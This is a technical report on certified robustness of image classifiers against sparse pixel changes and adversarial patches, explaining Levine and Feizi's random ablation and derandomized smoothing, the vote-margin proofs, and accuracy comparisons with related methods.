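# Random ablation and derandomized smoothing: certifying image classifiers against sparse pixel changes and adversarial patches

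## What the attacker may change and what a certificate promises

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign" to a picture. An attacker who changes a small part of the picture can often make the network return a different label, even when the change is obvious and would not fool a person. Random ablation and derandomized smoothing are related methods for building classifiers that provably withstand such changes. Both run a network on many copies of the picture, each with most of the content removed, and take a vote among the answers. A small change appears in only some of the copies, so counting the votes can be enough to prove that it could not have changed the outcome. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland published random ablation in 2019 and derandomized smoothing in 2020.

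### Scattered pixels and patches

The attackers in this field change few pixels, but they can change those pixels by any amount. Much of the research on attacks against classifiers instead concerns an attacker who changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice, which usually requires direct access to the digital image.

In an L0 attack, the attacker can change a limited number of pixels, anywhere in the image, to any values. The name comes from the L0 distance ‖x − x′‖₀, the number of pixel positions at which images x and x′ differ. An attack of size ρ satisfies ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ ρ. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a pixel once, no matter how many of its color channels change. Some other work counts each channel separately, so pixel counts from different papers are not always comparable.

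An attacker can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing only a few pixels. Levine and Feizi cite an attack by Carlini and Wagner that needs to change an average of 8.5 pixels on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and 5.9 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 1,024-pixel color photographs.

In a patch attack, the attacker controls every pixel inside one contiguous region of bounded size and usually chooses where the region goes. This is the standard model of a sticker on a real object. In the best-known case, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), black and white stickers arranged to look like graffiti made a road-sign classifier classify a real stop sign as a Speed Limit 45 sign. The attack worked in all of the images taken in the lab and in 84.8% of the video frames captured from a moving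 car. It used several stickers, so a guarantee about one patch would cover it only if a single patch of the permitted size could enclose them all. With just one sticker, the same team made a standard classifier label a microwave "phone".

An m × m patch changes at most m² pixels, so it is also an L0 attack with ρ = m². Any classifier that is provably safe against m² scattered pixels is therefore safe against the patch, though the reverse does not hold. But a patch guarantee obtained this way covers far more attacks than it needs to. On a 224 × 224 image, a 32 × 32 patch becomes an attack on 1,024 pixels, and the proof has to allow for every way of choosing 1,024 pixels out of 50,176, while a real patch has only 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. Levine and Feizi (2020) tried using an L0 defense against patches in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*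 and got poor results, which is why patches have their own method.

### Why testing against known attacks was not enough

Testing patch defenses against known attacks and reporting the remaining accuracy proved unreliable. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) re-examined two defenses that clean up the image before classification. Local Gradient Smoothing damps regions where neighboring pixel values differ sharply, because adversarial patches tend to look noisy. Digital Watermarking looks for dense clusters of pixels to which the classifier's error is unusually sensitive and masks them.

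On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy under 42 × 42 patches was 78% with Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% with Digital Watermarking when the attack ignored the clean-up step. Chiang and colleagues then let the attack take the defense into account. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they included the smoothing step in the attacker's gradient calculation. Digital Watermarking's masking step has no usable gradient, so they treated it as if it did nothing in that part of the calculation. Accuracy fell to 14% and 13%, respectively, and to 3% and 5% with 60 × 60 patches, even though the attacker was weak and could place patches only in the corners of the image.

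The problem lies more with this kind of evidence than with those two defenses. Accuracy under the best known attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, and nobody knows how loose the bound is until someone finds a better attack. More recent defenses have the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) benchmarked 11 defenses for networks that both locate and name objects. It concluded that attacks built with the defense in mind can substantially bypass existing defenses, although some designs hold up better than others. *SpaNN* (2025) proposes a patch detector of the same name and reports that an attack tuned only against SpaNN also pushed two older detectors, Jedi and Themis, well below the detection rates that their own papers had reported against informed attackers.

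A certificate proves, without a search for attacks, that no attack of a given kind and size can change the classifier's answer on a given input. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defense, including the network's parameters. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) assume this full knowledge in *PatchCleanser*, a defense that masks parts of the image, and also let the attacker freely choose the patch's content and position.

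The guarantee is narrow in scope. A certificate for one 32 × 32 patch does not cover a 40 × 40 patch, or two patches at once, and the defender has to choose a size in advance. Zheng and colleagues count this among the main limits of certified defenses. The patch's shape matters less, because an attacker who controls a square can leave some of its pixels unchanged. As Chiang and colleagues point out, a certificate for a square therefore also covers every shape that fits inside it.

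### A proof by counting votes

An *ablation* is a copy of the input in which everything is gone except a chosen subset of pixels, a column or a block. The *base classifier* is the network that labels each ablation. The *smoothed classifier* is the whole arrangement: it returns the label that the base classifier gives most often over the ablations. All certificates of this family rest on the same argument:

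Each vote uses only a small part of the input, so most votes do not depend on the attacked pixels. The attacker can change only the remaining votes, and therefore cannot change the prediction if the vote margin is large enough.

In a hypothetical example, a base classifier votes on ten ablations of a photograph of a stop sign, and a patch of the permitted size can touch at most two of them, wherever it is placed. This number of attackable votes is called Δ, so Δ is 2 here. The classifier votes "stop" on eight ablations and "speed limit" on two, so the vote margin, meaning the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, is 6. In the worst case, the patch changes two "stop" votes to "speed limit", and "stop" still wins 6 to 4. The same attack would turn a 7–3 vote into a 5–5 tie and would reverse a 6–4 vote.

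Each vote the attacker captures can move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the general condition that the margin must exceed 2Δ. With Δ = 2, the margin must exceed 4, so the 8–2 vote meets the condition, but the 7–3 vote, with a margin of exactly 4, does not.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every ablation they touch, so it works for any base classifier, however large or opaque. This assumption is pessimistic, because real patches will not always change every vote they touch. An image that fails the test may therefore still be safe.

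The defender can control which pixels each ablation keeps, and that choice sets Δ. Levine and Feizi illustrate this in their 2020 paper with an 8 × 8 image and a 3 × 3 patch, where each ablation keeps four pixels. If the four pixels are scattered at random, the patch touches about 46% of the possible ablations, and the winning class needs a margin of more than 92% of the votes. If they form a 2 × 2 block, the patch touches 25%, and a margin of just over 50% is enough.

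### Sampled and exact guarantees

To defend against scattered pixel changes, each ablation keeps a random subset of the pixels, and there are far too many subsets to evaluate them all. Levine and Feizi's preferred setting for MNIST keeps 45 of 784 pixels, which allows about 4 × 10⁷³ ablations. Random ablation therefore samples them, using 10,000 per prediction in most of their 2019 experiments, to compute a statistical lower bound on the winning label's true share of the vote.

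The resulting certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error rate that the defender picks (0.05 in those experiments, unless stated otherwise). The uncertainty comes entirely from the defender's sampling, so a cleverer attacker does not increase it. At α = 0.05, a run over 100 images should produce at most five false certificates on average. It will usually produce fewer, because an image whose true vote share is above the threshold cannot receive a false one. More samples allow a smaller α or a tighter bound but require more computation.

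Derandomized smoothing uses a small fixed set of ablations, for instance one for each column position in the image, so the defender can evaluate all of them and count the votes exactly. The certificate is therefore deterministic, with no failure probability α. If the margin exceeds 2Δ, no patch of the stated size can change the answer. An exact count also certifies somewhat more images, because the margin doesn't have to cover estimation error.

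### Reading the accuracy figures

Two percentages summarize a certified classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly (Salman and colleagues call it standard accuracy). Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly *and* for which the proof holds against a stated kind and size of attack. A wrongly labeled image counts against certified accuracy even if its vote is lopsided, so certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

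Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy under attack, while accuracy against one particular attack is an upper bound, and the two can be very far apart. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports both for PatchCleanser on a traffic-sign benchmark, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With an ordinarily trained network, the defense certified 1.7% of test images but classified 72.8% correctly under an actual adversarial patch, so its worst-case accuracy could be almost anywhere between those figures. Training the network on masked images raised certified accuracy by about 52 points, to 53.5%, and tested accuracy by about 8, to 80.9%, so most of the gain is in what the defender can prove. The test patches targeted the undefended network, and an attack aimed at the defense itself might well have lowered the tested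 figures.

Both measures require test images with known labels. Xiang and colleagues treat certified accuracy as an estimate of how the defense will perform in use and do not claim a guarantee for individual images in the wild. On an unlabeled image, a wide enough margin still proves that no permitted attack can change the answer, but not that the answer is correct. *PatchCensor* (2021) likewise warns that "certified robust" does not mean "certified to be correct".

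### Recovery and detection

The guarantee so far is *certified recovery*, which means the classifier keeps returning the label it gave the clean image, whatever the attacker does within the limits. Other defenses offer *certified detection*, which allows the label to change as long as an alarm goes off. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines both in terms of g(x), the label of a clean image x. Recovery requires g(x′) = g(x) for every attacked version x′. Detection requires an alarm on every x′ for which g(x′) ≠ g(x).

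Detection is the weaker guarantee because an attacker who cannot cause an undetected error may still be able to trigger the alarm at will, leaving the system with no answer to act on. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a fully autonomous car, which has no human driver to take over. The definition alone also allows a defense that raises the alarm on every image. Some papers, but not all, rule this out by requiring that the alarm stay off on the clean images they certify.

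*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes a further disagreement about which attacked images must trigger an alarm. Some researchers require an alarm for every attacked image with a wrong label. Others, including Zhou and colleagues, require one for every attacked image whose label has changed. These definitions can give different results when the classifier was already wrong before the attack. If it labels a clean stop sign "yield", and still does so after someone adds a patch, only the first definition requires an alarm. A detection percentage should therefore be reported with the definition used, and it should not be ranked against recovery percentages. In the work on ablation, certified accuracy refers to recovery.

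### Patch sizes

Papers usually state the size of a patch as a share of the image's area. ImageNet pictures normally enter the network at 224 × 224 pixels, and the customary sizes there are 1%, 2% and 3%. *CertMask* (2025) still uses them, together with 0.4% and 2.4% for CIFAR-10. Converted to whole pixels, they come to:

| Images | Stated share | Square patch | Pixels | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
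| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1% | 23 × 23 | 529 | 1.05% |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 2% | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 2.04% |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 3% | 39 × 39 | 1,521 | 3.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 0.4% | 2 × 2 | 4 | 0.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 2.4% | 5 × 5 | 25 | 2.44% |

The 42 × 42 patches in the earlier papers are also "2%" patches. In 2020, Levine and Feizi used ImageNet pictures of 299 × 299 pixels, and a 42 × 42 square covers 1.97% of that area. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) used 32 × 32 patches on 224 × 224 pictures so that its results would be comparable.

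A square patch that covers only 2% of the image's area spans about a seventh of its width, and a defense that votes over columns depends on the width. These percentages are shares of the image that enters the network, so the same sticker on the same sign takes up a larger percentage as the camera gets closer.

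## Certifying a prediction against scattered pixel changes

In random ablation, each copy of the image keeps k randomly chosen pixels, with k small enough that most copies contain none of the ρ pixels an L0 attacker changes.

In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with a random 90% of the pixel values dropped. It labeled 81.1% of the test images correctly, against 93.9% for a network that used whole images. The network could classify images from so few pixels because neighboring pixels tend to be alike. They tested their defense against attacks but had no certificate, which Levine and Feizi's counting argument made possible shortly afterward.

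### The procedure

For an image with d pixels, Levine and Feizi proceed as follows:

1. Train the base classifier on ablations, each of which keeps k randomly chosen pixels of a training image.
2. Given a new image, draw a first batch of random ablations, run the base classifier on each and note the leading label.
3. Draw a second, larger batch and count the votes for that label. From the count, compute p, a lower bound on the label's share of the vote over all possible ablations.
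4. Compute the attackable share Δ for ρ = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The certificate is the largest ρ for which p − Δ is still above 0.5.

They use the same k in training and at test time, and to save time they remove the same pixels from every image in a training batch. A fixed k may not be best for training. Hosseini and colleagues got 83.0% accuracy instead of 81.1% on images with 90% of their pixels dropped when they varied the drop rate at random during training.

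### The bound and its proof

Write C(d, k) for the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d, and pᵢ(x) for the share of those C(d, k) ablations of image x that the base classifier labels i. Levine and Feizi's theorem states that if x′ differs from x in at most ρ pixels, then for every label i

|pᵢ(x′) − pᵢ(x)| ≤ Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k).

To prove it, we split the subsets of k pixels into those that contain a changed pixel and those that don't. A subset without changed pixels produces the same ablation from x and x′, so the base classifier gives it the same label for both images. These subsets therefore contribute equally to pᵢ(x) and pᵢ(x′), and any difference comes from the subsets that contain a changed pixel. Those subsets add at least zero and at most their proportion of all subsets to each share, so the two shares differ by at most that proportion.

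A subset of k pixels avoids all ρ changed pixels only if it comes entirely from the other d − ρ pixels, and there are C(d−ρ, k) such subsets. The remaining subsets, which each contain at least one changed pixel, make up a proportion Δ of the total. An attacker who changes fewer than ρ pixels affects fewer subsets, so the bound covers those attacks too.

For a single changed pixel, Δ is simply k/d, the chance that an ablation keeps that pixel. For more pixels, the untouched proportion is a product of ρ factors,

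C(d−ρ, k) / C(d, k) = (1 − k/d) × (1 − k/(d−1)) × … × (1 − k/(d−ρ+1)),

so every further pixel removes a nearly constant fraction of the votes that were still safe.

If a label has a share of at least p before the attack, it has at least p − Δ afterwards. The prediction is therefore certified when p − Δ > 0.5, because no other label can then have as large a share.

On MNIST, d is 784. With k = 45 and ρ = 8, each of the eight factors is about 0.942 and their product is 0.622, so Δ is about 0.378. The leading label needs more than 87.8% of the votes to certify the prediction against changes to 8 pixels, and more than 91.4% for 9.

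On ImageNet, with d = 50,176, k = 1,000 and ρ = 16, Δ is about 0.275, so 77.5% of the votes are enough to certify the prediction. Δ is smaller than in the MNIST example, even with twice as many changed pixels, because an ImageNet ablation keeps only one pixel in 50, compared with one in 17 for MNIST.

### When to count the runner-up

The 0.5 condition treats all the losing votes as if they belonged to one rival. If they are spread over many labels, the margin condition, which requires a vote margin above 2Δ, can certify the prediction for a larger Δ. Suppose the leader has 60% of the votes and no other label has more than 5%. The 0.5 condition then holds for Δ below 0.10, and the margin condition holds for Δ below 0.275. If only two labels receive votes, the conditions are the same.

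The drawback of the margin condition is extra estimation error. The 0.5 condition requires only a lower bound on the leading label's probability. The margin condition also requires upper bounds for all the other labels, and because the bounds must all hold at once, each has to be more cautious. Levine and Feizi used the 0.5 condition in their experiments and warned that the extra error could be large when there are many classes.

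With enough samples, the margin condition gives higher certified accuracy than the 0.5 condition, even with 1,000 classes. In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) divided the permitted error rate equally among the labels and drew 100,000 ablations per image. On 500 ImageNet images with k = 1,000, certified accuracy rose from 60.2% to 63.4% against one changed pixel and from 58.6% to 60.8% against five. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, it rose from 70.4% to 74.6% against one changed pixel. They also proved that essentially no larger certificate is possible without further knowledge of the base classifier. The 0.5 condition is still the sensible default when there are few samples and many classes, or when nearly all the losing votes go to one label.

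### Sampling and abstention

Levine and Feizi took their sampling procedures from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), where the prediction is the label the network most often gives to copies of an image with random noise added to every pixel. Most of the ablation experiments use 1,000 random ablations to choose the candidate label and 10,000 new ones to measure how often the network gives that label.

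The two batches have to be separate because the leading label in a sample may lead partly by luck, so estimating its share from the same sample tends to give too high a value. Picking the wrong label in the first batch does little harm, since the second batch's estimate of that label's share will almost always be below one half, in which case the procedure issues no certificate.

The lower bound p is the true vote share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. With α = 0.05 and n = 10,000 ablations, the candidate needs about 8,840 votes to push p above the 87.8% in the MNIST example, only roughly half a percentage point more than an exact count would require. Even if every sampled ablation votes for the candidate, p is α^(1/n), or 99.97%, because some unsampled ablations could vote differently.

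The label that the classifier returns in ordinary use is also an estimate, with its own test and error rate. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues compares the counts of the top two labels and tests whether the difference could plausibly have arisen by chance if both labels were equally likely. If so, the classifier abstains. Levine and Feizi count an abstention as an error when they report clean accuracy. At their preferred settings, the classifier abstained on 0.45% of MNIST images (k = 45), 0.93% of CIFAR-10 images (k = 75), and none of the 400 ImageNet images (k = 1,000).

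An attacker can make abstentions common. The certificate concerns the vote over all ablations, and an attack inside the certified radius might leave the correct label with 50.1% of that vote. The label still wins, but a sample of 10,000 ablations will usually not show a clear winner, so the system returns no answer. Cohen and colleagues describe this weakness in their own method and suggest certifying a margin above one half. In the ablation setting, a defender could require, for example, p − Δ > 0.52. A sample of 10,000 would then separate the top two labels about 98% of the time, even if a single rival held all the remaining votes.

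### Choosing how many pixels to keep

The defender mainly has to choose k. Levine and Feizi trained a separate base classifier on MNIST for each of 20 values of k and reported each one's median certificate, the largest ρ at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. The table below shows six of these settings, and its last two columns are calculated from the formula for Δ.

| k | Clean accuracy | Median certificate | Vote share needed for 8 pixels | Most pixels a unanimous vote can certify |
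|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 | 68.8% | 26 |
| 30 | 94.68% | 7 | 76.9% | 17 |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 | 87.8% | 11 |
| 60 | 97.78% | 7 | 97.3% | 8 |
| 80 | 98.37% | 5 | impossible | 6 |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 | impossible | 5 |

At k = 20, the required vote share is low, but the base classifier often cannot identify a handwritten digit from so few pixels. Keeping more pixels makes its votes more consistent, and at first this gain outweighs the growth in Δ. Between k = 45 and k = 60, however, clean accuracy rises by only one point, while the vote share needed for an 8-pixel certificate rises by more than nine. At k = 80, more than half of the ablations contain at least one of the 8 changed pixels, so even a perfect base classifier could not produce that certificate. The best median, 8 pixels, occurs at both k = 40 and k = 45, and Levine and Feizi chose 45 for its slightly higher clean accuracy.

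On CIFAR-10, median certified robustness peaks at 7 pixels, at both k = 50 and k = 75. The larger k is again preferable because its clean accuracy is higher, at 78.25% against 74.21%. Both accuracies are far below the 93.02% that the same type of network reaches without the defense. Raising k to 150 increases clean accuracy to 85.22% but reduces the median to 4 pixels.

Part of the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from overfitting. At k = 75, the base classifier correctly classified 99.33% of ablated training images but only 74.08% of ablated test images. Levine and Feizi had not expected this, since the same ablation rarely occurs twice in training. A larger network narrowed the gap only slightly.

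On ImageNet they tested three values:

| k | Clean accuracy | Median certificate, all test images | Median certificate, correctly certified images only | Most pixels a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.75% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.00% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.50% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

The test set had 400 images, so the difference in clean accuracy between k = 1,000 and k = 2,000 is only six images and means little. An undefended network of the same type reaches about 76% clean accuracy.

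The two median columns differ so much because a misclassified image ranks below every certified one. The classifier gets 61% of images right, so half of the whole test set is about 82% of the correct images, and the overall median of 16 pixels is fairly low for a correct image. The median correct image has a certificate of 33 pixels, which requires a nearly unanimous vote and is one short of the limit of 34. For such images, k determines the size of the certificate. A better base classifier would add almost nothing to it, but would help with the images that the present one gets wrong.

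The median also shows only a small part of how certified accuracy falls with attack size, as *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) warns. That paper proposes a rival method and compares it with random ablation on MNIST. A defender who expects a particular ρ should choose k for that ρ.

The difference was large when Levine and Feizi certified against 25 changed pixels in 2020. On CIFAR-10, k = 25 gave a certified accuracy of 13.28%, while k = 50, one of the two best settings by the median, gave zero. On MNIST, the best setting they tried, k = 5, gave a certified accuracy of 7.58% and a clean accuracy of only 32.44%, and every setting from k = 25 upward gave a certified accuracy of zero. Any network would get zero at those settings, because more than half of all ablations include at least one of the 25 changed pixels.

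The defender can narrow the search for k before training anything, because Δ stays below one half only while k is less than roughly 0.69 × d/ρ, which is about 28 for ρ = 25 pixels on CIFAR-10. The defender still has to train several base classifiers with values of k below that limit, then compare their certified accuracy at the chosen ρ and their clean accuracy on images held out from training.

### Marking a pixel as removed

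The network takes an ablated image as an ordinary array of numbers, so the defender needs a way to encode that a pixel's value has been removed. Setting removed pixels to black does not work, because black is also a real pixel value, and most of an MNIST image is black.

Levine and Feizi doubled the number of channels to encode removed pixels. A gray value s between 0 and 1 becomes the pair (s, 1 − s), and a removed pixel becomes (0, 0). White is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and mid-gray is (0.5, 0.5). The two numbers add up to 1 for every real pixel and to 0 for a removed one, so the code for a removed pixel does not favor any shade. Color images get six channels, for red, green, blue and their inverses, and a removed pixel becomes six zeros. The network only needs a wider input layer. On ImageNet, where Levine and Feizi standardized the channels first, the code for a removed pixel is still unique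 but no longer equally distant from every color.

They also tried a simpler encoding that fills each removed pixel with the mean color of the training set. Hosseini and colleagues had similarly set dropped values to zero, which is mid-gray on a scale from −1 to 1. On MNIST with k = 45, using the mean color lowered clean accuracy from 96.72% to 96.27% and the median certificate from 8 pixels to 7. On CIFAR-10 with k = 75, it lowered accuracy from 78.25% to 77.71%, and the median certificate stayed at 7 pixels.

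The loss is small because the mean is seldom a common pixel value. Hardly any pixel in an MNIST digit is exactly that dark gray, so the removed pixels still stand out from the black and white ones. The theorem holds for any encoding whose fill value does not depend on the input, and the choice among these affects only how well the base classifier does. If the defender filled the gaps with the mean color of the image under test, one changed pixel would shift that mean and alter every ablation, and the proof would fail.

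### Random values in place of removed pixels

In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) developed a different L0 certificate at about the same time. Their method keeps each value in the image with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one of the other possible values. It then takes a vote over the base classifier's predictions on many of these copies, in which nothing marks the original values.

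In Levine and Feizi's comparison, random ablation certified a median of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for Lee and colleagues' method. They attribute the difference to how much information about the image each copy retains. If an ImageNet picture is treated as 150,528 separate 8-bit color values and Lee and colleagues' method keeps each value with probability 0.1, the leading label needs 59.6% of the votes to certify the prediction against one changed value. With the same 59.6% requirement, random ablation could keep 14,521 values, or 9.6% of the total.

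The two kinds of copy thus contain almost the same number of original values. In the ablation, each original value carries its full 8 bits, for a total of 116,168 bits. In the scrambled copy, any value might be a replacement, so the total is only about 50,590 bits. The calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, which is untrue of photographs, so the roughly twofold difference is only an illustration. Still, the scrambled copy puts the base classifier at a disadvantage, because it has to recognize the object without knowing which nine-tenths of the picture to disregard.

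The two papers measure their medians slightly differently. Lee and colleagues count each color channel separately on ImageNet, so their median of 1 means a single channel of a single pixel. On MNIST, they first rounded every pixel to pure black or white. They also drew 100,000 samples and used 99.9% confidence. Levine and Feizi got the same medians when they repeated their own MNIST and ImageNet certifications with those settings, so the sampling settings did not distort the comparison.

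Jia and colleagues removed the problem with the channels by converting both methods to whole pixels and running them on the same number of test images:

| Certified accuracy | 1 pixel | 3 pixels | 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, random ablation | 60.2% | 59.6% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet, Lee and colleagues | 33.8% | 10.4% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random ablation | 70.4% | 67.0% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues | 18.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

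The comparison uses the best of five noise settings for Lee and colleagues' random replacement method at each attack size, but only one value of k per dataset for random ablation. If anything, this favors the older method.

### How an actual attack compares

Levine and Feizi also tested their MNIST classifier with the Pointwise attack, which Schott, Rauber and colleagues introduced in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). The attack adds black and white specks to an image until the classifier gets it wrong. It then restores the changed pixels one at a time, keeping the image misclassified, until no more can be restored. It uses only the classifier's answers, which suits a classifier whose vote counts have no usable gradient.

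Levine and Feizi ran the attack ten times on each of 275 test images, with k = 45 and 10,000 ablations per query, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. The median was 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an undefended network.

The paper compares this with a median of 22 pixels for the best earlier defense, a model by Schott and colleagues that classifies a digit by trying to reconstruct it. The improvement over that model is uncertain, because the 2018 version of Schott and colleagues' paper reports 36.5 pixels for the same kind of model under the same attack.

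The certificate gives a median of at least 8 pixels, and the attack succeeded with a median of 31. The smallest change that defeats the classifier on a typical digit probably lies between these figures. The upper figure is less reliable. An attack designed around the ablations might need fewer pixels than one that starts from random specks. But Levine and Feizi counted an abstention as a success for the attacker, and the adversarial images they found lie on the boundary between two labels, so forcing a wrong label could take more than 31 pixels.

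Much of the gap comes from the proof's assumption that every ablation containing a changed pixel votes for the attacker's label. With 31 changed pixels and k = 45, about 85% of ablations contain at least one changed pixel. If all of those votes had gone to the attacker's label, the classifier would have failed with far fewer changes. Most of them must have stayed with the correct digit until the attack succeeded, because one or two changed pixels among 45 are often not enough to change the base classifier's answer.

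## How tight the pixel certificate is and when another method does better

The proof behind random ablation assumes that every vote that includes a changed pixel is lost, although the attack on MNIST suggests that most of those votes don't change. Even so, Jia and colleagues showed that no proof can certify more pixels from the same votes unless it uses something about the base classifier besides its vote shares.

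### Why the vote shares allow no larger certificate

Jia and colleagues sort the ablations into three sets: those only the clean image can produce, those only the attacked image can produce, and those both can produce. The shared ablations are the ones that keep no changed pixel, so they make up a fraction 1 − Δ of each image's ablations. The attack replaces the clean-only set, which makes up the remaining fraction Δ, with an attacked-only set of the same size.

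In the worst case, the base classifier gives the winning label to every clean-only ablation and the runner-up label to every attacked-only ablation. Suppose an MNIST digit gets 90% of the votes with k = 45, and one rival gets the other 10%. The margin of 80 points certifies changes to 8 pixels, for which Δ is 37.8%, but not to 9, for which Δ is 41.4%. A base classifier with these vote shares could fail at 9 pixels if the winner's 90% consisted of all the clean-only ablations (41.4%) and 48.6% from the shared set. The attack would then move 41.4% of the votes to the rival, which would win by 51.4% to 48.6%.

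No real network is likely to behave like this, but the vote shares alone can't rule it out. The same construction works for any vote, so the margin condition gives the largest top-1 certificate possible from vote shares alone. Jia and colleagues round the estimated shares to whole numbers of ablations, which can't make the certificate smaller, but this had a negligible effect on certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A larger certificate for the same votes would require more information about the base classifier, such as a proven limit on how often one changed pixel can alter its answer. Jia and colleagues leave the use of such information to future work.

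### Keeping the correct label among the top few

Many image-labeling services and search engines return several answers, so it may be enough for the correct one to stay on the list. Jia and colleagues extended the certificate to these top-k predictions. This report uses m for the number of labels returned, because k is already the number of retained pixels.

To push a label off the list, an attacker has to raise m rivals to at least its level, and these rivals have to share the captured votes. Let p be the label's share before the attack, and let q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ qₘ be the shares of its m strongest rivals, from weakest to strongest. The label provably stays on the list if, for at least one t from 1 to m,

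p − Δ > (q₁ + … + qₜ + Δ) / t.

The right-hand side is the highest average share that the t weakest of these rivals can reach if they receive all the captured votes. If that average is below p − Δ, at least one of them still has a smaller share than the label. For m = 1, the formula reduces to the margin condition.

In a hypothetical top-3 prediction, the correct label has 30% of the votes and its strongest rivals have 35%, 10% and 5%. The correct label has no top-1 certificate because it is not in first place. With t = 2, however, the condition holds for every Δ below 15%, which corresponds to up to 8 changed pixels on ImageNet at k = 1,000.

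Jia and colleagues proved that, for m > 1, the certificate is at most one pixel smaller than the best possible. The gap remains because votes come in whole numbers and can't always be divided among several rival classes in exactly the worst proportions.

On ImageNet, the correct label provably stayed in the top three for 69.2% of test images after changes to any 5 pixels, and in first place for 60.8%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 78.0% and 63.6%.

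The alternative at the time was to convert a certificate for L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers. Jia had earlier developed a method that produces a top-k certificate of this kind by adding Gaussian noise to every pixel. If color values run from 0 to 1, changing 5 pixels can move an image by up to √15, or about 3.87. After this conversion, the earlier method certified only 9.0% of ImageNet images for the top three, even with the best of five noise levels. An L2 certificate of that size has to cover far more than sparse attacks, including a change of almost 0.01 to all 150,528 of an image's color values.

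### One model for each group of pixels

A defender who can train many models can replace random subsets with fixed, non-overlapping ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) call this feature partition aggregation in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*. They divide the input's features (pixels, or columns of a table) into T groups, train a separate model on each group and let the models vote.

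Each feature belongs to one group, so changing r features can affect at most r votes. Each vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up narrows the winner's lead by two. The certified number of changed features is therefore half the lead, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if a tie would go to the runner-up. The guarantee is exact because the method uses no sampling.

The method leaves the attacker with about the same share of the votes as random ablation. With 115 models on CIFAR-10, each model sees about nine pixels, and 13 changed pixels can affect 11.3% of the votes, compared with 10.9% in random ablation with nine retained pixels. Any advantage therefore has to come from better votes or a better way of counting them. A model that always sees the same pixels probably has an easier task than one that must handle any random subset. Giving each model evenly spaced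 pixels instead of a random group raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also adapt a two-round election that Rezaei and colleagues proposed for a related defense. The first round selects the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so models that first chose another label also affect the result.

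Suppose 100 models vote 40 for "cat", 30 for "dog" and 30 for "fox", and ties go to "cat". The ordinary count certifies 5 changes. Now add a run-off between the top two classes, and suppose "cat" would beat either rival 65 to 35 in it. An attacker can reverse the second round by capturing 16 models, or eliminate "cat" in the first round by capturing 8. Elimination takes 8 because both rivals have to overtake "cat", and moving a vote from "cat" to "dog" narrows its lead over "fox" by only one. The run-off therefore certifies 7 changes.

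The table gives the median certificate on two image datasets and two tabular datasets. Weather has 128 features, and the task is to predict a temperature to within 3°C. Ames has 352 features, and the task is to predict a house price to within 15%.

| Median certificate | Random ablation, original | Random ablation, Jia and colleagues | Feature partition, ordinary vote | Feature partition, run-off |
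|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| MNIST | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Weather | 0 | 1 | 4 | not applicable |
| Ames | 1 | 1 | 3 | not applicable |

On MNIST, feature partition aggregation has a larger median than random ablation only with the run-off. At its largest median, 12 pixels, its clean accuracy is 87.2%, against 93.1% for random ablation at a median of 10. With fewer models, it matches random ablation's median of 10 with 96.1% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, feature partition aggregation has 62.4% clean accuracy at a median of 13 pixels and 75.0% at 10, against 64.7% for random ablation at 10.

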